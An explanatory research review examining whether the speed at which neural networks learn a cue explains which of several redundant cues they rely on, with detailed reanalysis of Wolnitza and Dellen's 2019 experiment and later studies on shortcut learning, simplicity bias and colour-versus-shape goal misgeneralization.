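# Whether learning speed explains which features neural networks learn

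## What does it mean to say that a network settles on the solution it reaches first?

A neural network learns to label images or other inputs by adjusting to examples whose labels are already known. Often several properties of those examples predict the label equally well. Such a property is called a feature, or a cue when researchers include several in an experiment on purpose. The network usually relies on one cue and neglects the rest. According to the speed account, this happens because training reaches a solution based on that cue first and more or less stops there.

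The choice matters because cues that predict the same label during training can later predict different ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that recognises cows well on grass but not elsewhere. Grass is a shortcut feature, which is easy to extract but useless once the setting changes. The animal's shape would be a core feature, because it still predicts the label in the new setting.

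A simpler case is enough for most purposes. It follows a design by Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* Every training image shows one object on a black background. Red circles have label 1, green squares label 2 and blue triangles label 3, while size and position vary at random. Colour and shape are then redundant cues, each with a predictivity (how often the cue gives the correct training label) of 100%. Their availability (how easily a given network can extract the cue from the pixels) may well differ.

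### How training works

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. In an image classifier with three labels, the architecture is a chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an image's pixels into a probability for each label. The parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers in that chain that training can change. Even a small image classifier has thousands of them.

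The objective, or loss, is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training set. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the images. The loss is about 1.10 if the network gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, and about 0.01 if it gives the correct label a probability of 99% on every image.

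Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which lists how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, and moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps, and η, the learning rate, scales their size. Each step usually uses only a small random batch of images, which makes the method *stochastic* gradient descent. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, so with 9,600 images in batches of 32, an epoch takes 300 steps. Convergence time is the number of steps or epochs training takes to reach a stated loss or accuracy.

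Training also requires a choice of starting parameters and a rule for when to stop. The starting parameters, called the initialisation, are normally small random numbers, so two runs of the same code can start with different values. A common stopping rule, early stopping, ends a run once the loss on a held-out set of images no longer improves. In the example, those images are again red circles, green squares and blue triangles, so a colour-based solution satisfies the rule just as well as a shape-based one, and the run ends before the network can learn anything further.

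Training also slows as the network's predictions improve. For each image, the gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. At p = 1/3 the gradient is 0.67, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. Once the network can classify the images by colour, little error remains to drive learning about shape. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as a property of cross-entropy, which encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor. The gradient never quite reaches zero, though, so learning slows without stopping completely.

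### How to tell which cue a network uses

Many parameter settings fit the training images perfectly, but some of these settings represent the same solution. Yunis (2026) points out in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that reordering the units of one layer, and reordering the next layer to match, leaves the solution unchanged.

Other settings compute different functions that agree on the training set. Three colours and three shapes make nine combinations, and the training set contains three of them. A rule can assign any of the three labels to each of the other six without making a training error, so 3⁶ = 729 rules fit the training set, even if only colour and shape count. "Label by colour" and "label by shape" are two of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified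 if it could return many predictors with similar error. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on data unlike the training data.

In a toy problem that Geirhos and colleagues use, a network must tell stars from moons, and it can do so by an object's shape, its location or its number of white pixels. All three rules give the right answer on the training images and on any new images drawn in the same way, so testing the network on such images won't reveal which rule it has learned.

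We can tell which cue a network uses by showing it images on which the cues disagree. For example, a red square has label 1 by colour but label 2 by shape. Scimeca and colleagues arrange the combinations in a three-by-three grid, with the training images on the diagonal and the conflict images everywhere else. They score the same network twice over the full grid, once with the colour label as correct and once with the shape label. A network that uses only colour scores 100% on colour and 33% on shape, because the two labels agree in three of the nine cells. Its shape score on the six conflict cells alone is zero. No network can score 100% on both, but one that follows colour in four conflict cells and shape in the other two would score 78% on colour and 56% on shape.

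A network might also give a red square the label 3, which fits neither cue. Such answers suggest that it uses a cue nobody listed, such as the number of coloured pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a related check, which is to alter one cue in the test images, keep the rest, and see whether accuracy drops. Both tests identify the cue that drives the output. Shape may still be present in the network's inner layers even if the output doesn't depend on it.

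### Minima, saddle points and basins

The word "settles" comes from picturing training as movement over a landscape, where each location is one setting of the parameters and height is loss. A minimum is a setting from which no small change lowers the loss. It may be a single point or part of a connected region, like a level valley floor. A saddle point is also level, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as on a mountain pass. Gradient descent can move very slowly near a saddle point because the slope is almost zero, so training can look finished when it isn't.

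A basin of attraction is the set of starting parameters from which a given training procedure ends at a given kind of solution. Yunis uses the image of a ball dropped on hilly ground, which comes to rest in a different hollow depending on where it started. Scimeca and colleagues define basins by cue, so the colour basin contains every starting point from which training produces a colour-based network. Because basins are defined for a given training procedure, changing the learning rate or the order of the batches may move some starting points into a different basin. A basin contains the starting points rather than the solutions training reaches from them, so a very large basin could in principle lead to a small region of solutions.

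### The speed account as four claims

According to the speed account in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019), the loss has two equally deep minima, one for each cue, and the network converges to the one it can reach in fewer iterations.

Taken literally, the claim that a network settles on the solution it reaches first is a little odd, because each training run ends at only one solution. We therefore need a further measurement to define "first". One option is to train some networks on images where only colour predicts the label and others on images where only shape does, then compare how long they take to converge. Another is to test a single network at many points during training on images where colour and shape indicate different labels, and see which cue it starts to follow earlier. The two measurements needn't agree,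 since learning one cue may interfere with learning the other when both are present.

The account then comes apart into four claims that researchers can test separately:

1. Cues differ in convergence time for a given network.
2. Among redundant cues, the network uses the one with the shortest convergence time.
3. It uses that cue *because* the convergence time is short.
4. Having come to use the cue, the network keeps using it as training continues.

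Convergence time is straightforward to measure, but interpreting it can lead to circular reasoning. Wolnitza and Dellen define the complexity of a cue as the number of iterations a network needs to learn it, which makes "simpler cues are learned faster" true by definition. Connecting speed with simplicity bias (the tendency of trained networks to use simple functions of the input when complex ones fit equally well) therefore requires a separate measure of simplicity. The link between how fast a network learns a cue and whether it uses that cue is not circular, as long as the speeds come from runs with one informative cue and the choice comes from runs with both.

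A correlation between how fast a network learns a cue and whether it ends up using that cue doesn't show that speed caused the choice. Colour might be quick to learn and also fill a large share of parameter space, both because a simple function can compute it. Speed would then predict the choice without causing it. Testing whether speed is the cause requires changing the speed or order of learning, for example by training on shape alone before colour becomes informative. If the network still ends up using colour, either speed never mattered or the network started with shape and later dropped it. Only tests during training can distinguish these two explanations.

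The claim of persistence rules out that second possibility. A 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, describes the extremes. Under maximum path dependence, the circuits (working parts of the network) that form early survive to the end, and features learned early can "screen off" the need for later ones. Under minimum path dependence, new circuits often replace old ones, and the order of learning doesn't affect the result. The speed account needs something close to the maximum, at least until training stops. The stopping point matters because a network that uses colour at epoch 50 and shape at epoch 5,000 looks persistent to a researcher who stops at epoch 100.

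### The rival explanations

If a network uses colour and neglects shape, that alone is not evidence for any particular explanation. To distinguish between the explanations, we need cases where they predict different results.

On the volume account, a network uses colour because colour-based solutions fill more of parameter space. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe a direct way to test such ideas, called guess and check, in which parameters are drawn at random until the network happens to fit the training set. This involves no gradient descent, so learning speed plays no part. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) states the corresponding prediction for performance on new data, that gradient descent and random choice should reach a given kind of minimum with similar probability. If the networks found by random draws use colour about as often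 as trained networks do, volume is enough to explain the choice. If trained networks use colour much more often, training contributes something, though not necessarily through speed.

On the flatness view, the loss rises more gently around colour-based solutions, and noise in training moves a network out of narrow minima and into wide ones. One can test this against the speed account by taking a trained network that already relies on shape and continuing to train it on the ambiguous images. The flatness view predicts that the network will drift towards colour, while the speed account predicts that it will keep using shape because that solution is already adequate. However, flatness is hard to define. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) repeats the warning that a suitable rescaling of the parameters can turn a flat minimum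 into a sharp one.

The preference might also exist before training begins, if the random layers of an untrained network already separate red from green better than circles from squares. Fitting a simple classifier to those layers, once for colour and once for shape, would test this. If the classifier does better on the cue that also converges faster, the initial bias is better seen as a reason for that cue's speed than as a rival to the speed account. If it does better on the slower cue, the speed account predicts that the trained network will still prefer the faster one.

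Finally, a preference for colour could develop or strengthen late in training, after the network fits every image, because gradient descent keeps widening the margin by which the correct label outscores the others. Pakman and colleagues cite a proof that, on problems a linear rule can solve, gradient descent converges to the solution with the largest margin. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) argues that this can't be the only reason shortcut features dominate. If learning speed explains the preference, the network should already follow colour on conflict images when training accuracy first reaches 100%. If margin widening explains it instead, colour's advantage should appear or grow after that point, and early stopping should remove much of it.

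## What did the original measurement of convergence time by cue find?

The idea that neural networks keep whatever they learn first dates back to at least 2018, when Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues wrote in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* that "the simplest explanation is the one they converge to first". Their evidence was mainly mathematical and concerned features that occur more or less often in the training data. A year later, Wolnitza and Dellen ran a more direct test with two cues, each meant to be enough to classify every image. They timed how long networks took to learn each cue alone, then trained networks on both together. By their count, the networks learned one cue about nine times faster than the other, and when both were available they used the one they learned faster.

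That result fits the speed account. Wolnitza and Dellen's explanation of it is less well supported, and some of the evidence against it is in their own tables.

### The images and the networks

Each image is a 30-by-30 grid of pixels that are either on or off. The images fall into three classes, and two cues indicate the class.

The pattern cue consists of 27 lit pixels at random positions. The pixels are spread evenly over the image in class I, clustered in the centre in class II, and clustered in the corner in class III. The symbol cue consists of three small symbols at random places in the image, each with nine lit pixels. Class I has one "+" and two "x", class II has two "+" and one "x", and class III has three "+". Both cues light 27 pixels in every class, so a network can't identify the class by counting lit pixels.

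A network needs only the rough location of the lit pixels to use the pattern, but to use the symbols it must distinguish two small shapes wherever they appear and count each kind. Wolnitza and Dellen call the pattern the low-level cue and the symbols the high-level cue.

Wolnitza and Dellen made four datasets of 30,000 images each, with 22,500 for training and 7,500 for testing. One contains both cues, one only symbols and one only patterns. The fourth, which they call the distorted dataset, also contains both cues, but in 23% of its images the pattern comes from the wrong class while the symbols remain correct, so the pattern is the less reliable cue.

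Each network took the 900 pixels as a list of numbers and passed them through one, two, three or ten hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 10, 100 or 500 units. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Unlike the convolutional networks common in image recognition, such a network has no built-in way to recognise a symbol in a new place, so it has to learn what a "+" looks like in each part of the image. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 90,403 parameters.

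Wolnitza and Dellen trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 32 images, or about 703 steps per epoch. They used early stopping, with a limit of 1,000 epochs. Their figures are averages over five runs.

### The networks used the pattern

Wolnitza and Dellen tested each trained network on all four kinds of image. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for one hidden layer of 100 units:

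| Trained on | Tested on both cues | Tested on symbols only | Tested on patterns only | Tested on distorted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.46 | 33.26 | 96.17 | 75.61 |
| Symbols only | 67.93 | 100 | 38.69 | 67.95 |
| Patterns only | 79.18 | 33.48 | 99.25 | 64.33 |
| Distorted data | 96.31 | 85.01 | 77.38 | 87.09 |

After training on both cues, the network classified 96.17% of the pattern images correctly but only 33.26% of the symbol images, which is what guessing among three classes would give. Network size hardly mattered. Across all twelve combinations of depth and width, accuracy was between 32.8% and 33.4% on symbols alone and at least 91% on patterns alone.

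A score at chance on symbols alone does not quite prove that the network makes no use of symbols. The test removes the pattern completely, so its images have half as many lit pixels as the training images. Because the symbols are placed at random, their pixels also form a roughly even scatter, which a pattern-based network could classify as class I every time. This could hide a small influence of symbols on the output.

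The distorted test images are a better check because the cues disagree in 23% of them. If the network was right on 97.46% of the images where the cues agree, as it was on the ordinary test set, those images contributed 75.04 points of accuracy. The network scored 75.61%, which leaves about half a point for the images where the cues conflict. It therefore gave the symbols' label in only about 2.5% of the conflicts, and an occasional misreading of the pattern could account for much of that. So the main finding holds up. With both cues available, these networks used the pattern and made almost no use of the symbols.

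### What the epoch counts measure

Wolnitza and Dellen report how many epochs training took to converge on each dataset, with the standard error over five runs:

| Training data | Epochs to convergence |
|---|---|
| Both cues | 45.8 ± 0.8 |
| Distorted data | 69.6 ± 4.15 |
| Patterns only | 95.2 ± 2.2 |
| Symbols only | 849.0 ± 115.45 |

They don't state which network size these counts describe. A reasonable guess is one hidden layer of 100 units, since they treat that network as representative elsewhere. Because the size isn't stated, readers can't check from the paper whether the gap between the cues grows or shrinks with depth.

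The figure for symbols probably understates how long training would have run before stopping by itself. An average of 849 epochs with a standard error of 115 means that at least one of the five runs lasted 964 epochs or longer. (The longest run is as short as possible when four runs last about 964 epochs and one lasts about 387.) Training was limited to 1,000 epochs, so some runs may have reached the limit.

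A larger problem is that the four counts don't measure the time to reach the same accuracy. Wolnitza and Dellen describe them as the epochs needed to converge to the final test accuracy, which differs between datasets. The symbol networks ended at 100% and the pattern networks at 99.25%. Comparing when each first passed 90% would be a fairer test of speed, but we don't know when that happened.

Early stopping could exaggerate the difference. Wolnitza and Dellen used the programming library Keras but don't give their settings. If they kept the default for Keras' *EarlyStopping* function, training ended when the loss on held-out images stopped improving. A network that classifies every held-out image correctly, as the symbol networks did, can keep lowering this loss for a very long time just by becoming more confident. The pattern networks still made errors, because 27 evenly scattered pixels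 sometimes cluster in the centre by chance, and training can't make those images clear. As a network grows more confident, its loss on the images it gets wrong rises, and eventually this outweighs the gains on the others and training ends. Some of the gap between 95 and 849 epochs would then reflect how cleanly each cue separates the classes rather than how soon the network learned it.

This would also explain why the network trained on both cues needed only half as long as the one trained on clean patterns. If it uses only the pattern, the symbols are clutter, and it should need at least as long. But the clutter could have made more images ambiguous and so triggered early stopping sooner, which would fit the network's lower final accuracy of 97.46%, against 99.25% for clean patterns.

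This doesn't make it likely that symbols are the faster cue. When training on both cues ended, after about 46 epochs, the network could recognize patterns well but symbols not at all (again assuming that the counts apply to the network in the accuracy table). That is decent evidence that the network learns the pattern first when both cues are present. But the ninefold difference shouldn't be taken as a measurement of relative speed.

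### Were there two equally deep minima?

Wolnitza and Dellen infer from these counts that "two equally deep local minima exist." They offer this as a possible explanation and didn't test it directly. They report no training loss for any network, so the equal depth is an assumption. They also didn't examine the loss around the trained networks, as later researchers did when looking for separate basins, so the paper contains no evidence that either solution is a minimum.

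The assumption of equal depth isn't obviously right, even on the reported accuracies. The symbols determine the class exactly, but the pattern leaves a few images ambiguous, and a network that relied on the pattern misclassified about 2.5% of the test images that contained both cues. If a network that relied on the symbols could reach 100% on those same images, its solution would be deeper, and the pattern-based network would have settled on the worse one. That would make the case for speed more striking, because speed would have decided the outcome even against a better solution.

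But a symbol-based network might not reach 100% there, because its perfect score came from images containing only symbols. When Wolnitza and Dellen tested the same network on images with both cues, the extra pixels lowered its accuracy to 67.93%. It hadn't seen such pixels in training, so this score doesn't show how well it could have learned to ignore them. The missing experiment is to train a network on images in which the pattern pixels remain but are drawn without regard to class, so that only the symbols carry information, and to record the loss over time. This would measure how low the loss gets when the network relies on symbols, and how long that takes, under the conditions in which the cues compete.

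Early stopping raises a separate doubt about the word "minimum", because it can end a run while the training loss is still falling. A network that stops at epoch 46 might be in a minimum and never learn to use the symbols, or it might still be moving slowly toward a solution that uses them too. The result is equally compatible with both possibilities. Training some of the networks for another few thousand epochs on the same images, with early stopping turned off, would have helped to distinguish them.

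### What happened when the pattern became the worse cue

The distorted dataset was partly an attempt to change the outcome, and it did. After training on it, the network with one hidden layer of 100 units scored 85.01% on symbols alone, up from 33.26%. Wolnitza and Dellen take this as support for their explanation. They argue that if the minimum for the pattern is now higher than the minimum for the symbols, the network will move towards the symbols.

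The pattern now leaves a lot of loss. If the misleading patterns are evenly divided, the best a network can do using the pattern alone is to give the indicated class a probability of 77% and split the rest equally between the other two. Its cross-entropy is then about 0.70, compared with 1.10 for guessing and close to zero for a network that reads the symbols perfectly.

The timing is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Training on the distorted data took about 70 epochs, while training on symbols alone took 849. If the counts describe this network, it mostly learned the symbols in less than a tenth of the time they supposedly require, despite a misleading pattern. The 849 epochs therefore can't be the time needed to learn anything useful about the symbols. Perhaps most of the learning happens early, and the remaining epochs add the last few per cent or increase the network's confidence.

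This also matters for the main result. After 46 epochs of training on both cues, there was no measurable knowledge of the symbols, whereas 70 epochs on the distorted data were enough to reach 85%. The extra 24 epochs could explain the difference, but it seems more likely that the reliable pattern held back the learning of symbols by leaving so little error to correct. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had already named such interference gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) later developed a theory of how networks can minimise the loss with some of the useful features and never discover the rest. If that happened here, learning the pattern early mattered because it left little gradient for learning the symbols, an effect that is missed if the two cues are treated as simply taking different amounts of time to learn.

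The network used both cues when they disagreed, as Wolnitza and Dellen themselves conclude. It scored 87.09% on the distorted test images. By the same estimate as before, the 77% of images whose cues agreed account for about 74 of those points. The remaining 13 points mean that it gave the symbols' label in about 56% of the conflicts. Wolnitza and Dellen's explanation has one minimum for the pattern and another for the symbols, but the network was at neither, so it had not moved cleanly from one to the other.

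The deepest networks are a more serious difficulty. These are the accuracies on symbols alone, in per cent, after training on the distorted data:

| Hidden layers | 10 units per layer | 100 units per layer | 500 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.31 | 85.01 | 86.45 |
| 2 | 58.99 | 84.16 | 93.03 |
| 3 | 59.85 | 81.75 | 87.58 |
| 10 | 39.67 | 32.99 | 42.45 |

With ten layers of 100 units, the networks kept relying on the pattern even though it was wrong in 23% of the training images. They scored 32.99% on symbols alone and 93.36% on patterns alone, and the standard error on the symbol score is so small (0.21) that all five runs must have been at chance. Networks of the same size reached 98.97% when trained only on symbols, so they were capable of learning them. Wolnitza and Dellen predicted that the network would move to the lower minimum, but here it didn't. They remark only that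 "some differences can be found" between network sizes.

Of the five ten-layer networks with 500 units, four apparently stayed with the pattern and one learned the symbols. Their average score on symbols was 42.45%, with a standard error of 9.39. When four of five runs agree and the fifth differs by some amount D, the average shifts by D/5 and the standard error is also D/5. Subtracting 9.39 from 42.45 gives 33.06, which is chance, so the figures match four runs at chance and one at about 80%. Hardly any other set of scores would produce them, since no run should fall much below chance. The scores on patterns (86.15 ± 7.88) split in the same way, into four runs at about 94% and one at about 55%. All five networks had the same kind of data and the same training procedure, and presumably differed only in their starting parameters and the order of their batches.

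These deep networks contradict the paper's explanation, but they are fairly good evidence for the plain speed account. Wolnitza and Dellen combine two rules. When the minima are equally deep, the network learns the one that training reaches first, and otherwise it learns the deeper one. Gradient descent cannot apply the second rule, because it follows the slope at its current position, regardless of how low the loss is elsewhere. If the pattern solution is a true minimum and training gets there first, the network should stay there, even if a better solution exists. Most of the ten-layer networks did that. The shallower networks, which learned the symbols too, must have had a downhill route from the pattern to a mixed solution, so the pattern alone was never a minimum for them. Early stopping is again a possible alternative explanation, since deep networks can spend many epochs on a plateau,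 and a run that ended there would look the same.

### One pair of cues

Wolnitza and Dellen present their finding as one about abstraction, and their paper's title refers to the "less abstract cue". Since their measure of complexity is itself a learning time, the experiment can't show that abstraction slows learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* later moved towards an independent measure by using artificial data in which the researchers set the predictivity of two features and properties that they expected to affect availability.

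In these images, the pattern is a simpler cue than the symbols by a standard that doesn't involve training time. A network can read the pattern by giving each pixel a fixed weight based on its distance from the centre and adding up the weights of the lit pixels. No such sum works for the symbols, because they can appear anywhere and a single lit pixel is almost no evidence of which symbol it belongs to. The volume account may therefore predict the same choice as the speed account. The experiment can't distinguish the two accounts, because Wolnitza and Dellen never changed how fast the networks learned a cue while keeping the cue itself the same.

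They had hoped to develop methods for steering a network towards chosen cues, for instance by labelling the relevant cues in the training images, but no such study seems to have appeared. dblp's *Babette Dellen* page, a publication list last updated in July 2024, includes the 2019 paper only as a preprint and lists no sequel. Wolnitza's doctoral thesis, *6D-Posenbestimmung und 3D-Objektrekonstruktion mittels der 2D-Form von Bildsegmenten* (2022), is instead about how a robot can estimate an object's position and orientation from its outline.

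The experiment also compared only two cues. The sixty runs with both cues present leave little doubt that these networks favor this pattern over these symbols, but they provide only one comparison for testing whether speed predicts use, and a random guess would be right half the time. A proper test needs many pairs of cues, preferably including some in which the faster cue isn't also the one that looks simpler to a human. Scimeca and colleagues were among those who later compared a larger set.

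## Is the cue that is learned faster usually the one the network uses?

The network probably does usually use the cue that is learned faster, but most of the evidence concerns how easy a cue is, and little of it concerns how long a network takes to learn one. Wolnitza and Dellen tried to time each cue on its own. Later researchers mostly ranked cues by some other measure of ease and then checked which one the network used. It was usually the easier cue, sometimes even when that cue predicted the label less well. But there are exceptions, and it is often unclear whether the network quickly learned the cue it used or already represented much of it before training began.

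### Redundant cues

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on datasets in which two of these features predicted the label perfectly and the third was random. To test which features a trained network had retained, they froze it and fitted a decoder, a simple linear classifier, to predict shape, texture or colour from the activity in the network's upper layers.

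When colour and shape both predicted the label, the decoder recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted it, the decoder recovered shape better than texture. Both results match what Hermann and Lampinen had found in untrained networks, where colour was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Colour and texture never competed, so there are only two comparisons, and random guessing would get both right one time in four. Colour could also be decoded perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer before training, so finding it there afterwards doesn't show that the network learned it. The result for shape is more informative, because in two of AlexNet's layers the decoder recovered shape less well after training than before, even though shape predicted every label. In other runs, features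 unrelated to the label also became harder to decode after training.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested which feature a network's output depends on, rather than which features its layers contain. Each image had a handwritten digit from MNIST on top and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 below. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. After training the networks, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image picked at random. The replaced half still looked normal but carried no information about the label.

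All four network designs still separated the classes perfectly, with a score of 1.00, when the photographs were replaced, while replacing the digits lowered their scores to between 0.50 and 0.54, roughly the 0.5 expected by chance. The result held for three different pairings of digits and photographs.

The networks could have learned the photographs, since one of the four designs, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. But the two halves weren't quite equal, because the digits allowed perfect accuracy on new images and the photographs apparently didn't. Shah and colleagues also ended training once the loss fell below 0.01, which a network can presumably reach soon after learning to tell 0 from 1.

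They also built artificial data with a definition of simplicity that doesn't refer to learning time. Each input is a list of numbers. A "linear" number separates the classes with one cut, while a "5-slab" number needs four because the classes alternate in five bands. Given one linear number and 249 5-slab numbers, each perfectly predictive, the networks used only the linear one. This definition avoids the circularity in Wolnitza and Dellen's measure of complexity, but the result links use to simplicity rather than directly to learning speed. The linear number was very plausibly also faster to learn, but this is an assumption.

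### When the easier cue predicts less well

In several experiments, networks did not switch to the harder cue as soon as it became the better predictor, so ease was more than a tie-breaker.

Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each list contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the entries could compute. The hard feature was whether two particular entries in the second half differed, which no weighted sum can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied on it when the easy feature barely predicted the label, but relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label 80% of the time.

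The network loses accuracy by following the easy feature. A network that does this is right 80% of the time, while the best rule for these data, which follows the hard feature whenever the two disagree, is right 90% of the time. However, there were only 256 training examples, which gave the network little data for learning the hard feature well.

Shah and colleagues found a similar effect with 40,000 examples. They made the linear number uninformative in 10% of cases, which limited any rule based on it alone to 95% accuracy. They also added 49 seven-slab numbers, each of which was enough to predict every label. Even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings, the networks scored about 94% to 95% on new data and did not use the slabs.

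The networks' accuracy on the *training* data was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The linear rule can't account for that, so the networks must have memorised most of the roughly 2,000 examples that it got wrong. This is weak evidence against the idea that a network stops at the first adequate solution, because the linear rule left a good deal of error and training continued to remove it, though without learning the better feature. Speed could still explain the result if memorising 2,000 exceptions took fewer steps than learning a slab, but nobody measured how many steps either took.

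In both of those experiments, the harder feature required a more complicated function. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes a cleaner test in which the two features are equally simple. Each is a single number that contributes to a list of 100 inputs, and the researchers made one of them more available just by scaling up its contribution. The core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut feature was right only 85% of the time but 64 times larger, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, behaved similarly on images where the colours of a circle and a square both helped predict the label and the circle covered more pixels.

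Scaling up a feature probably makes it faster to learn, because larger inputs tend to produce larger gradients. But scaling also gives the feature more influence over the output of a network with random weights, so the volume account predicts the same result.

How available a feature is depends on the network as well as the data. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) smoothed the activation functions of CLIP models, large networks trained on captioned images. After the change, one model was 2.42 times as sensitive to gradual changes across an image as to fine detail, up from 1.59 times. They didn't test redundant cues against each other, but the result is a reason to be careful about calling a feature easy without naming the network.

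Most of this evidence comes from toy data. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in real images where fine texture matters, including tissue scans, fabrics and ground surfaces. The networks relied mainly on a few low-frequency components, which are gradual changes in brightness or colour that often come from shading or the camera. Removing these components from both the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%.

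It's surprising that removing information helped, because a network with access to the whole image could in principle have ignored the shading and done at least as well. On CIFAR-10, where objects have clear shapes, the gain was only 0.6%, so the problem isn't universal. Şirin and colleagues suggest that the fine detail is harder to learn, but a rise in accuracy doesn't show whether it is also learned more slowly.

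### Results that don't fit so easily

The ordering of colour, shape and texture hasn't held up as a general rule. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained ResNet-18 on images that each contained two of ten features, including plain shapes, textures and coloured circles. They then tested it on images whose two features indicated different classes. The network usually followed the feature that covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed, and with size controlled they found no preference for any type of feature. Hermann and Lampinen's ordering may therefore depend on how they drew their objects. This doesn't count against the claim that networks use the easier cue, but it means that "colour is easy" can't explain which cue a network uses.

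A harder case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of labels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined an experiment in which agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. In later mazes that offered a yellow gem and a red line, those agents went for the gem, apparently because they had learned the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze, changing only the random seed within each batch. (The seed sets both the initial weights and the mazes that the agent trains on.)

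Most agents again chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid. In the green grid, a green line looks the same as the yellow line did in training, so an agent that finds the line through that grid goes to it and appears to have learned the shape. An agent that uses the red grid barely detects a green line and goes to the gem.

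To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured each agent's preference between a green line and a red line, and used it to predict the same agent's choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The prediction explained 56% of the variation between agents, so other factors, perhaps including shape, could account for the rest. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

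This result contradicts any version of the speed account that gives each cue one speed for a given type of network and predicts one winner. A version that allows for near ties could survive. The red and green grids offer nearly equivalent ways to find a yellow line, and if a network learns two cues at almost the same speed, small differences in the starting weights could decide which one gets ahead. Shah and colleagues similarly found that when every feature was equally simple, separately trained networks ended up using different ones. But unless someone measures the speed of each cue for each seed, a near tie could be used to explain any result. To test the account, one could take one set of starting weights, train from it once with only the red grid informative and once with only the green, and see whether the faster run predicts which grid the agent uses when both are informative.

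In the most recent maze study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects that combined three colours and four shapes, and tested each agent in 276 environments with two objects to choose from. Agents trained on a single goal tended to choose objects that shared its shape over objects that shared its colour, the reverse of the earlier maze result. A cross was the most influential feature and the colour black the least. The objects and mazes differed from the earlier ones in several ways, so it's hard to say what reversed the result. But together with Wolff and Wolff's findings, it suggests that networks don't simply favour colour, as they once seemed to.

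The apparent exception that sounds most damaging is weak. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) compared people with a convolutional network, ResNet-50, on new objects made of coloured patches. Both an object's overall shape and a second cue, such as the colour of one segment or the size of the patches, indicated which of five categories it belonged to. In a 2021 preprint of the study, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that networks "always" learned to use the most predictive feature. If so, predictivity would determine which feature a network uses, and learning speed would be irrelevant.

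The experiments don't support that, and the abstract of the published version drops the word "always". The second cue predicted the category in all the training images, and shape predicted it in either 100% or 80% of them. The network relied more on the second cue when both were perfect predictors, and used it almost exclusively when shape was less reliable. Shape was never the better predictor, so Malhotra and colleagues didn't test whether the network would give up its favoured cue for a more predictive one. People, by contrast, kept using shape in three of the four experiments even when it was the less reliable cue.

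### What the researchers timed

None of these studies bases its conclusions on how long a network takes to learn each cue alone. A few contain evidence about the order in which a network learns the cues when both are present, and the best of this evidence is in *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020).

One experiment used handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own colour. In 1% of the training images the colour belonged to a different digit, so the cues were not completely redundant. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on test images in which digit and colour were unrelated, compared with 96.41% for a network trained on such images. The link between digit and colour did almost no harm to a network trained to name the colour, which scored 99.97%. The results were similar for photographs with different kinds of visual corruption, such as blur. Accuracy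 at naming the object fell from 80.00% to 22.72%, while accuracy at naming the corruption fell only from 99.62% to 98.34%.

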